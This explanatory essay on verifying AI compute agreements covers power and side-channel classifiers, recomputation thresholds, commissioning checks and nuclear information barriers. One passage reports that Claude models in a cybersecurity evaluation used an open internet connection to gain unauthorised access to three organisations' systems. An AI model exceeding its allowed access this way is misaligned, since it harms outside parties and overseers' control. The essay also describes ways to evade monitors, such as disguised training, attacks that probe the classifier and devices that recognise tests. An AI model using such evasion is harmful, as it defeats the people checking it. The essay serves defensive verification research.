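Computing centres first tried to identify jobs from monitoring data so that they could use their machines more efficiently. In 2022, Tang and colleagues released labelled monitoring logs from a university cluster as the MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge and invited others to identify the jobs. The challenge showed that ordinary workloads can be recognised from such logs, but the people who ran these jobs weren't trying to disguise them.

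Rahman and Tajdari included an opponent in their study. They took nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Nvidia's software already provides these readings, which include power, temperature and memory use. The researchers' classifier, a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy on held-out runs, but wrongly flagged 3.06% of the time windows without training. At that rate, a monitor using 30-second windows would produce about 88 false flags a day on a GPU that never trains.

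They then devised 20 families of disguises over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. The disguises included slowing the GPU's clock, occupying memory in advance and mixing training with inference. A classifier trained only on ordinary work missed some disguises completely. After training on all the disguises except the one under test, it detected 95.2% on average, not counting the final round.

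In that round, the attacker could examine the classifier. In one attack, the attacker ran a copy of it continuously, trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 30%, and switched to other work when the estimate rose. The final round's attacks evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After the classifier was trained on all but one of the round's attacks, it detected the remaining attack only 43% to 87% of the time. These figures all assume that the operator can't falsify the readings, even though the readings come from inside the operator's own machines.

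An external probe doesn't need that assumption. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that it had not trained on. They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The ranges below are 95% intervals over the 17 models:

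| Disguise | Detected after training on ordinary work only | Detected after training on the other three disguises too |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the optimiser step into pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing training down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so its optimiser step is very short. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that detects the brief dip in current during this step, which raised detection in the bottom row to at least 98% with the better-trained classifier. But they designed the rule after finding the weakness, so this figure is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform against a disguise they haven't seen.

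A classifier that works in one setting may also fail in another. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on eight GPU models gave more than 99% accuracy on the ninth, but a classifier trained on one consumer card often fell below 50% on data-centre chips. Kimpson tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings, which also came from an H200 with a current probe but used a different sampling rate. The classifier trained with disguised workloads caught all three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference, but it also labelled every window of permitted prompt reading as training. The classifier trained without them mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading but completely missed one of the three hidden runs. Kimpson notes that the verifier could not have predicted either result from the classifiers' training data.

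A verifier may only be able to place a meter on the supply to a rack or a building, where the current of many GPUs adds together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a detector for that setting entirely on simulated readings. When many GPUs train one model, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, and draw roughly 30% less power during the exchange. The cycle repeats about once a second, but its frequency wanders. The detector divides five minutes of readings into $N$ short frames and calculates $L_{kj}$, which measures how strongly frequency $k$ stands out in frame $j$. It then finds the path through the frames with the best score:

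$$V=\frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j j}-\sum_{j=2}^{N}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right].$$

The second sum penalises jumps in frequency, so a rhythm whose frequency drifts slowly scores high and random fluctuations score low. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run exceeded it. The detector then found at least 96% of undisguised training, as long as the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

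Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle hid training well. The strongest form of this disguise hid 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a small real training run needed 93% more computing to reach the same result with it. Over a simulated day, combining the evidence from successive recordings exposed 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

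These rates are predictions about real buildings, and the false-alarm rate is the less certain one. The model of training power is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised their own model of inference power and did not check it against real readings. Real inference may be more regular than their model, because servers that only read prompts, or work through a large batch of requests, can follow a cycle much like that of training. On a real A100, the card's own power management produced an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever the load varied, which is inside the range that the detector searches. The simulation also left out batteries large enough to smooth the load, which an operator might install for ordinary reasons. Measuring one GPU wouldn't settle these questions, because it has no other GPUs to exchange results with, and on the A100 the training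 cycle changed the power by only about 0.4%.

Before these experiments, Scher and Thiergart argued in 2024 that classifying work from power readings would probably be difficult. They assumed the opponent would be a well-resourced state that could run any code it liked to imitate permitted activity. They also expected more efficient algorithms and training spread over many sites to make many verification methods harder to defend. No experiment described here tested a classifier against such a strong opponent. The experimenters invented the disguises themselves, and detection fell sharply against even some of these when the classifier hadn't trained on them.

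Scher and Thiergart thought classification could become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the prover's code. The verifier would then know what each recording contained, and the recordings would come from the same chips and workloads that it would later monitor. Kimpson's monitor uses this idea and flagged at least 99.9% of windows in every group of disguised training. But the labels are correct only if the verifier controls what runs during the recording.

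### How different may an honest rerun be?

Recomputation does not entirely avoid the problem of classification, because even honest reruns differ slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ, and the order of additions depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on one large model without random sampling, produced 80 different answers. The verifier therefore needs a threshold that separates rounding differences from a real change.

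Karvonen and colleagues compare text token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. For each possible next token $i$, a model computes a score $\ell_i$. Many systems then add a random number $g_i$, multiplied by a setting $T$ called the temperature, and choose the token with the highest total. If the prover and the verifier start from the same random seed, they use the same $g_i$. The verifier can then calculate how far the prover's token $t^*$ falls short of its own best choice $\hat t$:

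$$\delta=(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(\ell_{t^*}+T g_{t^*}).$$

The difference $\delta$ is zero if the two tokens match, which happened more than 98% of the time in honest runs. It is small when rounding has changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens, and can be large when the prover has used another model. The verifier caps extreme values, averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on trusted hardware.

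Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three language models, creating violations by changing one setting at a time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they detected a model compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. They split their data in half by token, so tokens from the same answer could appear in both the calibration and test sets. Holding out whole answers would have been a stricter test.

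The threshold also depends on which runs count as honest. With matching hardware and software on both sides, the method detected two small changes to one of the models: a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a deliberate bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the scores and picked one of the top two tokens at random. When the calibration set included several types of GPU, the method could no longer distinguish either change from ordinary variation.

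A different but legitimate software package produced discrepancies as large as those from the 8-bit change, and Karvonen and colleagues excluded it from the main calibration set. In a real agreement, the parties would have to settle which software is acceptable before anyone could set the threshold.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is inconvenient at scale. The 3,200 random challenges that would catch misreporting of one record in a thousand would cover about three false records on average, but would also produce about 32 false alarms. The verifier could recheck the flagged records with more tokens, as long as the prover had stored enough data.

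Later work shows that a tester's choice of threshold can easily make a method look more accurate than it is. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) covers 30 questions, each of which a language model answered three times. On the held-out half of the questions, the method accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs of answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs from different questions. An earlier version had reported perfect separation, partly because it chose the threshold on the same pairs it scored and partly because it hadn't fixed the prompt. Fixing the prompt lowered the false-rejection rate on held-out questions from 15.6% to 2.2%.

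Those 45 honest pairs came from only 15 questions, and the method wrongly rejected an honest answer on one of them. Counted by question, the false-rejection rate is 6.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to 29.8%, so the test can't rule out a true rate of one question in four.

For training, the tolerance must also depend on the length of the recomputed stretch. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that rounding differences grow with the number of layers and training steps between checks. Shorter stretches allow a tighter tolerance but require the prover to compute and store hashes more often.

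Some engineers choose a tolerance based on how much error a model can absorb before its answers get worse. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) describes one such method, which accepts a 0.5% loss of accuracy. That may be sensible for catching hardware faults, but a prover could substitute a model that needs less compute and stays within the same limit. For the rounded arithmetic that AI chips normally use, *Calibrating the Checksum* instead derives the lower limit on the threshold from how often fault-free hardware exceeds that threshold.

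Another option is to remove the differences between runs. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text quickly, checks it in a way that always gives the same result, and redoes any part that doesn't match. If every run gave identical output, the verifier could require an exact match instead of using a threshold. But Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical comparison to remain necessary because providers use different chips and software.

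### Devices that recognise a test

All of these tests rely on the device behaving in the test as it does in use, which Volkswagen's diesel cars did not do. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, Volkswagen's software tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully when these matched the schedule and reduced their effect on the road.

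Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University had already measured the difference in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The US limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and both met the limit in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, generally stayed at or below the limit.

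An unannounced laboratory test would not have exposed the software, because it recognised the test's driving pattern. Driving in different conditions exposed it. Later that month, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use.

Unannounced tests are useful when people could otherwise prepare, for instance by moving hidden jobs to another building before an inspector arrives. If the monitor's software could recognise a test, the inputs must look like normal use. It could identify a test from NIST's published sample inputs, a small model that nobody would run commercially, or training runs that testers always start on the hour. Testers can avoid these clues by using the site's usual models and data, randomising start times and varying how long tests last.

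Testers could also train a classifier to distinguish their tests from ordinary operation. If the classifier does no better than guessing, a device with the same information would probably struggle too, though a better classifier might still find a difference. Tests can expose a dishonest device even if it recognises most of them. Suppose a device reports violations only when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction $r$ of tests, it passes $k$ independent tests with probability $r^k$. A device that recognises 90% of tests has a 0.5% chance of passing 50 of them, but one that recognises 99% has a 61% chance.

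Another weakness of planted violations is that the prover usually has to run them and so knows which training runs are planted. A prover who had tampered with the monitor could signal it to report accurately during those runs. The verifier could make this harder by feeding test signals directly into the sensor at times the prover doesn't know, for example by passing a recorded training current through a second wire inside the probe's coil. That would test the sensor and its software, but not whether the probe is on the right cable.

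## How are installation and configuration errors found?

An installer may clamp the probe onto the wrong cable. Bench tests can't reveal such configuration errors, so engineers look for them during commissioning, the checks they make after installing equipment and before putting it into service.

### What the verifier would see

Some of these errors involve mirror ports, which many networks use instead of optical taps. The operator configures one port of a switch (the device that directs packets between cables) to send out a copy of the traffic passing through another port. Unlike an optical tap, a mirror port works only if it is configured correctly and is fast enough for the traffic.

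| Error | What the verifier would see |
|---|---|
| A link has no tap | Nothing unusual, because the records from other links look normal |
| A mirror port is reversed or copies only one direction | No traffic at all, or requests without answers |
| A mirror port is overloaded | Complete records at quiet times and missing packets at busy times, so honest transfers fail the hash check |
| A power meter has the wrong scaling factor | Plausible readings that are all wrong by the same ratio |
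| Clocks disagree | Answers that seem to come before their requests, or traffic that seems to belong to another job |
| Firmware is outdated | Often nothing, sometimes hashes that don't match because the old version handles packets differently |
| A debug port is open | Normal readings |
| A device still has its default key | Valid signatures, perhaps from the same key on several devices |
| An alarm threshold is wrong | Constant alarms, or none even during a violation |

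It is easy to overload a mirror port by accident. A 400-gigabit link can carry 400 gigabits a second in each direction, but a mirror port of the same speed can send only 400 in total. If the link is full both ways, the switch drops half of the copied packets, but a test under light traffic would not reveal the problem.

Scaling errors are common in metering because large supplies carry too much current to pass through the meter. Installers fit a current transformer, a ring around the cable that produces a small current proportional to the cable's. If 800 amps in the cable produce 5 amps at the meter, someone has to enter the ratio 800:5. Entering 400:5 halves every reading, but the graph still rises and falls with the load.

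A transformer fitted backwards makes the meter count the power on its conductor as negative. Large buildings receive their power over three conductors, each with its own transformer. If the load is spread evenly across them and one transformer faces the wrong way, a meter that adds the three readings reports only a third of the true total.

A debug port lets engineers inspect and change a device's internal state, and a default key is one that the manufacturer puts in every unit. They give someone else a way to alter the device or forge its signature later, but they don't affect the readings, so the verifier has to look for them directly instead of waiting for odd data.

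### How common such errors are

Compute monitors are too new to have failure statistics, but electricity companies have kept such statistics for years on a comparable device, the protective relay. A relay measures the current and voltage on part of the grid, compares them with settings an engineer has chosen, and disconnects that part if it detects a fault. It misoperates when it disconnects something it shouldn't, fails to disconnect something it should, or disconnects it too slowly. Electricity companies report these misoperations to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

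WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) covers the western North American grid, where 4.55% of relay operations in 2024 were misoperations. WECC, the regional reliability body, sorted the 214 cases by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect settings | 88 | 41% |
| Relay failure | 30 | 14% |
| Errors that crews left behind after working on site | 17 | 8% |
| Faults in the circuits that supply the relay's measurements | 17 | 8% |
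| Communication failure | 16 | 7% |
| Design errors | 10 | 5% |
| Logic errors | 6 | 3% |
| Control power, other and unknown | 30 | 14% |

Incorrect settings caused almost three times as many misoperations as broken relays. Incorrect settings and errors that crews left behind together account for 49% of the cases.

The proportions vary by region. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* reports a misoperation rate of 6.0% for Texas in 2025. Settings, logic and design errors were again the largest group, but made up only about a quarter of cases. ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* reports a rate of 7.22% for its region, where relay failures (29 cases) outnumbered incorrect settings (23). Human error still accounted for 39% of misoperations there, and equipment failure for 44%. NERC (2026) has chosen incorrect settings and relay failures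 as the focus of a detailed report on the 2025 cases.

A badly set relay enters these statistics only when something on the grid exposes the error, so the rates don't show what share of relays have a wrong setting. Of the 104 western cases involving settings, logic or design, 95 were unnecessary disconnections and only four were failures to disconnect. WECC attributes the imbalance to engineers' preference for settings that disconnect too readily over settings that might miss a fault. But an unnecessary disconnection is also easy to notice. A compute monitor that misses hidden training causes no power cut to alert its operators, so they might never learn that they had set it up wrongly.

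New equipment may have more of these errors. In the western region, misoperations from incorrect settings rose 60% in 2024, from 55 to 88. WECC suggests the increase may be related to new digital relays with unfamiliar configuration procedures, and to the loss of experienced staff. Every installer of the first compute monitors would be new to the equipment.

The mistakes were often simple. In every year from 2020 to 2024, wiring was the largest cause of the errors that crews left behind. Crews entered or wired the wrong transformer ratio, reversed a transformer's polarity, forgot to remove a screw that short-circuits the transformer during work, or left a relay on its test settings. WECC points out that an inspector can find a wrong ratio or a forgotten screw just by looking, and recommends that someone other than the installer check.

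### Checking the cables

The first check compares the building with its cable inventory, which lists every cable, the port at each end, and the tap that covers it. The inspector looks for each listed cable in the building, which finds cables that are missing or in the wrong place. To find unlisted cables, the inspector also has to go to each switch, compare the number of occupied ports with the number on the list, and look up each cable so that any extra ones can be explained.

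The inventory also has to cover every network in the building. Cankaya notes that some data centres keep their storage, management and computing networks physically separate, while others merge some of them. Separate networks are easier to check because a cable's position shows what it can carry. Some of Google's pods connect more than 9,000 AI chips, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one such pod, where taps that cover only the links between pods would not detect it.

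Tracing a random sample of cables finds widespread errors but not rare ones. If inspectors trace 299 cables and find every one correctly tapped, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. In a building with 40,000 cables, almost 400 could still be untapped.

A marked-packet test can cover all the listed links because software does most of the work:

1. The verifier generates a different random number for each direction of each link.
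2. Equipment at one end sends a packet containing that number.
3. The verifier computes the packet's hash and searches for it in the records of all the taps.
4. The hash should appear once, at the expected tap and with the expected direction and time.

If the test packet's hash is missing, the link may have no tap, or the tap may copy only the other direction. If the hash appears at a different tap, someone has probably swapped two cables or labels. The tester must make sure the packet takes the intended link, because networks spread traffic over parallel routes. The test should also run while the link is busy, because a mirror port that drops packets under load can still copy a single packet when the link is idle.

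The same packets can be used to compare clocks. Suppose two taps on a route record a packet going each way. Let $d$ be the travel time between them and $\theta$ the amount by which the second clock is ahead of the first. The time differences between sending and arrival are

$$\Delta_1=d+\theta,\qquad \Delta_2=d-\theta,$$

so $\theta=(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)/2$, provided that the packet takes equally long both ways. Over 500 metres of fibre, $d$ is about 2.5 millionths of a second. If the recorded differences are +40.0025 and −39.9975 milliseconds, the second clock is 40 milliseconds ahead. About 1.3 million full-sized packets can cross a 400-gigabit link in that time, so the verifier could easily match a record with the wrong traffic.

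Marked packets cannot reveal an unlisted cable. A dishonest prover could also send the marked packets over the tapped cable and route other traffic around it. The test is therefore much better at finding mistakes than deliberate bypasses. Cankaya recommends placing several taps along a route, which helps expose traffic that takes an unexpected path.

A claim that a computer has no outside connection needs its own test, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic was testing its Claude models' hacking ability in an environment that another company, Irregular, had provided. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026,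 but neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July. Anthropic acknowledges that validating every internet access path beforehand would have helped expose the problem. A simple first step would have been to try reaching an outside address from each machine. The six runs also don't show how many other runs had an open connection that no model used.

### Comparing packet counts

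A tap may lose traffic later even if every link passes the marked-packet test. Switches count the packets they send and receive on each port, so the verifier can compare these counts with the tap's. If the tap counts about half the packets, it may be copying only one direction. If the counts match at night but not during the day, the recorder or mirror port is probably overloaded.

The packet counts from the link and the tap have to cover the same period. On a full 400-gigabit link, starting one count a millisecond late makes them differ by about 33,000 packets, even if the tap has lost none. The tester can avoid this by starting and ending both counts at marked packets.

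The verifier can also compare taps with each other, which doesn't rely on counts from the prover's switch. A switch sends out only what it receives, apart from extra copies of packets meant for several recipients and a little traffic of its own. Suppose taps cover all the listed links of a switch, and in one hour they record 500 terabytes going in and 520 coming out. The extra 20 terabytes, an average of 44 gigabits a second, probably came in through a link without a tap.

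However, if the untapped link carries 20 terabytes in each direction, the recorded totals balance. The verifier would then have to match individual packets, looking for any recorded entering the switch but not leaving it, or leaving but not entering. This fails if the hidden traffic both enters and leaves through untapped links.

### Comparing power meters

Power meters allow a similar comparison. The main meter should equal the sum of the rack meters, plus the power lost between them and anything else on the same supply. The difference that remains is

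$$R=P_{\text{main}}-\sum_i P_i-P_{\text{loss}}-P_{\text{other}},$$

where $P_i$ is the reading from rack $i$. With perfect measurements, $R$ would be zero if every rack had a working meter.

In this example with invented numbers, each rack draws 125 kW, enough for about 90 GPUs at the 1.4 kW each assumed earlier, and one rack has no meter. The supply feeds only racks, so $P_{\text{other}}$ is zero. The verifier makes the comparison for a row of eight racks with its own supply meter, then for a building of 80 racks.

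| | Row of 8 racks | Building of 80 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Racks with a meter | 7 | 79 |
| Main meter | 1,023 kW | 10,165 kW |
| Sum of rack meters | 876 kW | 9,882 kW |
| Expected losses | 20 kW | 200 kW |
| Unexplained power | 127 kW | 83 kW |
| Margin for measurement error | 16 kW | 145 kW |

To calculate the margin, suppose the main meter has a typical error of 0.5% and each rack meter 1%, and that the estimate of the losses is uncertain by 0.5% of the load. If the errors are independent, the verifier squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root. For the building this gives

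$$\sqrt{51^2+11^2+50^2}\approx 72\ \text{kW}.$$

Doubling it gives a margin of about 145 kW, which measurement error alone would exceed only about one time in twenty.

In the row, the unexplained power is about eight times the margin, so the missing meter is obvious. In the building, the unexplained power from the same missing meter is within the margin, and a building with all 80 meters could easily give the same result. Comparing the readings over a month instead of an hour wouldn't help much, because the main meter's bias and the error in the estimated losses would remain. A separate supply meter for each row would solve the problem.

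Without separate meters, the prover could switch off the listed racks one at a time. Each time, the readings on the main meter and one rack meter should both fall by about 125 kW. If only the main meter's reading falls, the rack has no working meter. If the rack meter's reading falls by half as much, its scaling factor is probably wrong. A bias of 0.5% in the main meter changes a 125 kW step by less than 1 kW, so the test works even in the large building, as long as the other racks keep a steady load.

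Testing the racks individually also finds errors that cancel out in the total. If one rack has no meter and another rack's meter reads double, the sum is still right. But to find an unlisted rack, the prover would have to switch off all the listed racks and check whether the main meter still shows a large load. A prover deliberately hiding a rack could switch it off too.

Unexplained power use or a missing packet could result from a mistake or an attempt to cheat. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that a cheating prover could dismiss a real violation as a malfunction, while a verifier who treated every malfunction as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. He therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate them. Commissioning is a good time to collect examples, because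 the parties can trace each discrepancy to its cause before anyone relies on the results.

### Checking the settings

To find errors that leave the readings normal, the verifier needs a record of each device's firmware version, scaling factor, alarm threshold, open ports and public key. The device signs the record, and the verifier compares it with the approved version. Any difference needs an explanation. If two devices have the same public key, they probably still have a default key.

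A valid signature on a configuration record doesn't show that the settings are right. If an installer enters 400:5 for an 800:5 current transformer, the device will sign the wrong ratio. Someone therefore has to compare the record with the label on the transformer. The verifier should also try to connect to ports that the record lists as closed, and stage a violation to check the alarm threshold.

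WECC recommends similar checks for relays. Technicians should compare the settings before and after maintenance, and the engineers who issued the settings should review any change. If a test requires temporary settings, an alarm can show that they are still active. WECC also warns that when engineers test a relay against a simulated grid, the results are valid only if the relay runs the firmware version installed on site. Likewise, a compute monitor's bench-test results would not remain valid if the monitor were deployed with newer firmware.

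The prover can help find some of these errors. In Cankaya's proposed design, the prover copies everything a tap sends to the verifier and recomputes the hashes from its own data. An honest prover would quickly notice a tap that hashes packets incorrectly, because the error could make the prover look guilty. The prover has less reason to look for a link that nobody tapped.

All of these checks can become outdated as soon as someone moves a cable. Cankaya would have the parties continuously monitor the cabling of the taps and sensors, who enters the building, and which devices they touch. After any maintenance, the verifier could repeat the tests on the affected equipment.

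### Planting errors to test the inspectors

If an inspection finds no errors, the installation may be sound, or the inspectors may be bad at finding errors. To tell which, the parties can ask someone outside the inspection team to plant errors. Suppose this person swaps 20 cables and changes 20 settings, and the inspectors find all the swapped cables but only 14 of the changed settings. They have found 34 of the 40 errors, an overall detection rate of 85%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 93%.

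The inspectors can also use the result to estimate how many real errors remain. If they find $n$ real errors and detect a fraction $s$ of the planted ones, the installation originally had about $n/s$ real errors. Suppose they found 17 real errors, of which three were cabling errors and 14 were wrong settings. The overall detection rate of 85% gives an estimate of $17/0.85=20$ real errors, which leaves three undiscovered. But the inspectors found only 70% of the planted setting errors, so there were probably about $14/0.7=20$ real setting errors, of which six remain. The parties should therefore calculate the rate separately for each kind of error.

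The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. A swapped cable in a tidy rack may be much easier to notice than one behind a wall, and testers can't plant a kind of error that they haven't thought of. The person who plants the errors also has to keep a complete list and confirm afterwards that all of them are fixed. Otherwise the test could leave errors in the installation, as happened when crews left relays on their test settings.

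## How can parties who distrust each other accept the same device?

Inspectors who find every planted error have still only checked the equipment as it was during the inspection. If the prover then spends an hour alone with it, the inspectors' findings may no longer hold. The prover also worries about tampering, because the verifier may have built the device and hidden something inside.

Specialists in nuclear arms control distinguish authentication, which assures the verifier that a device is genuine and reports accurately, from certification, which assures the prover that the device is safe and leaks no secrets.

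The prover's need to inspect a device conflicts with the verifier's need to know that the prover hasn't altered it. Suppose the verifier supplies a network tap. The prover will want to open it and look for a hidden radio transmitter before it has access to customers' data. But once the prover's engineers have had the tap to themselves, the verifier can't be sure that they didn't swap a chip. If the verifier takes it back to check, the prover will want to open it again, because whoever held it last could have altered it.

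A tap is harder to inspect once it has been used. If it has handled unencrypted traffic, some of that traffic may still be in its memory, so the prover has good reason never to let it leave the building. The verifier may therefore have to finish authenticating the tap before installation, or rely on examining other copies of it.

The parties also differ in how much leakage they can tolerate. Cankaya argues that a small hidden channel out of the monitored servers need not ruin verification, because a prover can do little with secret AI work if almost none of the results can get out. But he thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter where the verifier's own processors handle model weights and customer data.

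### What nuclear verification tried

An inspector can check that a container holds a warhead by measuring the radiation from it. But the full spectrum, which shows how much radiation arrives at each energy, would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. An information barrier processes the detector's data inside a closed box and shows only an agreed result, such as a green or red light.

Hiding the data from the inspector protects the secret but makes authentication harder. If every container is genuine, the inspector can't tell a working device from one that always shows green.

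Cankaya describes two devices designed to be simple enough to check. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and showed inspectors only a pass or a fail. TRIS used custom circuits to perform a single operation on a compressed version of the spectrum.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency pursued a similar idea in the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the agency's inspectors to confirm that containers held plutonium from weapons without learning its shape or exact composition. Their attribute-measurement system would show inspectors only lights, indicating whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of two isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed threshold.

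Russian engineers built the system with American support. Building it in the host country made certification easier, but the inspectors then had to authenticate a device from a Russian weapons laboratory. To help them, the system had an open mode that displayed the full data from measurements of unclassified material. But correct results in open mode don't prove that the system behaves the same way in secure mode. Volkswagen's cars, for example, controlled their emissions during tests but not on the road. The initiative ended with a draft legal agreement that never took effect. The engineers demonstrated the system in 2009, but it never entered routine use.

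The UK and Norway designed their barrier together from the start. Hoibraten (2011) calls their project the first collaboration on verifying warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012) dates their first contact to 2006 and the start of work on the barrier to 2007.

In role-play exercises to try out the procedures, Norway played the nuclear-armed state "Torland" and the UK supplied the inspectors. According to the UK government, the teams used a first visit in December 2008 to negotiate what the inspection would cover and to see the facilities. The inspectors returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantling of a mock warhead. On that visit, the teams field-tested two jointly designed prototypes of the barrier for the first time (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010).

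The organisers had to keep real weapon secrets out of the exercises, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire nuclear weapons. The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) explains that they held the exercises in Norway and put a cobalt-60 radiation source in the mock warhead instead of weapon material. The field test therefore put no real secret at risk, and a host with a real warhead might have demanded much more before certifying the barrier. Because both sides designed the barrier together, they knew how it should work, but not whether a particular unit matched the design. Eight years after starting, the two governments were still reporting further research in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

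The parties also have to agree on how to use the equipment. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes an exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which the US and the UK played two fictional nuclear states. Before the monitoring visit, they negotiated which measuring and custody equipment to allow, and then the procedures for each item.

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University looked for electronics old and simple enough for both sides to trust. In 2019 they presented an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early home computers. It has only about 3,500 transistors, so engineers can realistically examine all of them. Its designers also couldn't have anticipated its use in warhead inspections, so they had no reason to build in a backdoor for that purpose.

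Old processors are fast enough for a measurement that can take minutes, but too slow for a network tap. A 6502 at its original speed can read at most about a million bytes a second, while a fully loaded 400-gigabit link carries 50 billion in each direction.

Cankaya concludes from this history that researchers have failed in three decades to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. He cites a review that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. The Trilateral Initiative is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a system can go unused for political as well as technical reasons. But the successful prototypes were all far simpler than anything that could monitor a data centre.

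### Choosing devices at random

Random selection can reduce the last-holder problem. The supplier delivers more copies of a device than the parties need. The parties draw lots to decide which copy to use and which to take apart, so a supplier who has altered some copies can't ensure that one of those is used.

Suppose ten devices arrive and the supplier has altered three. The parties choose one at random for use, and engineers take apart five of the other nine. The chance that the chosen device is an altered one is 3/10. In that case two altered devices remain among the nine, and the chance that the engineers pick five sound ones is

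$$\frac{7}{9}\times\frac{6}{8}\times\frac{5}{7}\times\frac{4}{6}\times\frac{3}{5}=\frac{1}{6}.$$

The chance that an altered device goes into use and the engineers find none is therefore $3/10\times1/6=5\%$, assuming they recognise every altered device they open. If they had only a 50% chance of recognising each one, the figure would be about 15%.

The supplier can choose how many devices to alter, and three is not the best choice:

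| Devices altered, out of ten | Altered device in use and none found | At least one found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 78% |
| 3 | 5% | 92% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

A supplier who alters one of ten devices has a 10% chance that the parties choose that device for use. Dismantling the other nine wouldn't lower this chance, because if the altered device is chosen, the rest are unaltered. Dismantling does create a risk that the supplier is caught, which is 50% with five inspections and 90% with nine. To lower the supplier's chance of success, the parties need more devices to choose from. With 100 devices and one altered, it falls to 1%.

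The verifier can examine some of the spare devices from a delivery for changes that would falsify the readings, while the prover examines others for hidden transmitters. Both then have to watch the chosen device until it is installed, because whichever party held it last could otherwise alter it. Random selection gives less protection if the site needs many devices. If the parties install 100 out of 200, a single altered device has a 50% chance of being installed.

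### Building a processor that both sides can trust

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" meant to be acceptable to all parties. It would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitor what goes to and from it, a combination called FlexHEG. The processor could sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing" without revealing the model. The parties could also configure it to block forbidden work.

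In effect, the processor would replace a neutral inspector whom rival states could never agree on. So each state would have to be sure that the processor contains no backdoor for another state. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest three ways to build that trust:

- The designers publish the complete design, and inspectors compare it with physical scans of randomly selected chips.
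- The processor runs on an FPGA. Anyone can audit the configuration, the chip's regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot, and engineers can vary the circuit so that a Trojan built in at the factory is unlikely to fit it.
- Several manufacturers each supply a processor. All of them run the same instructions, and the device compares the results.

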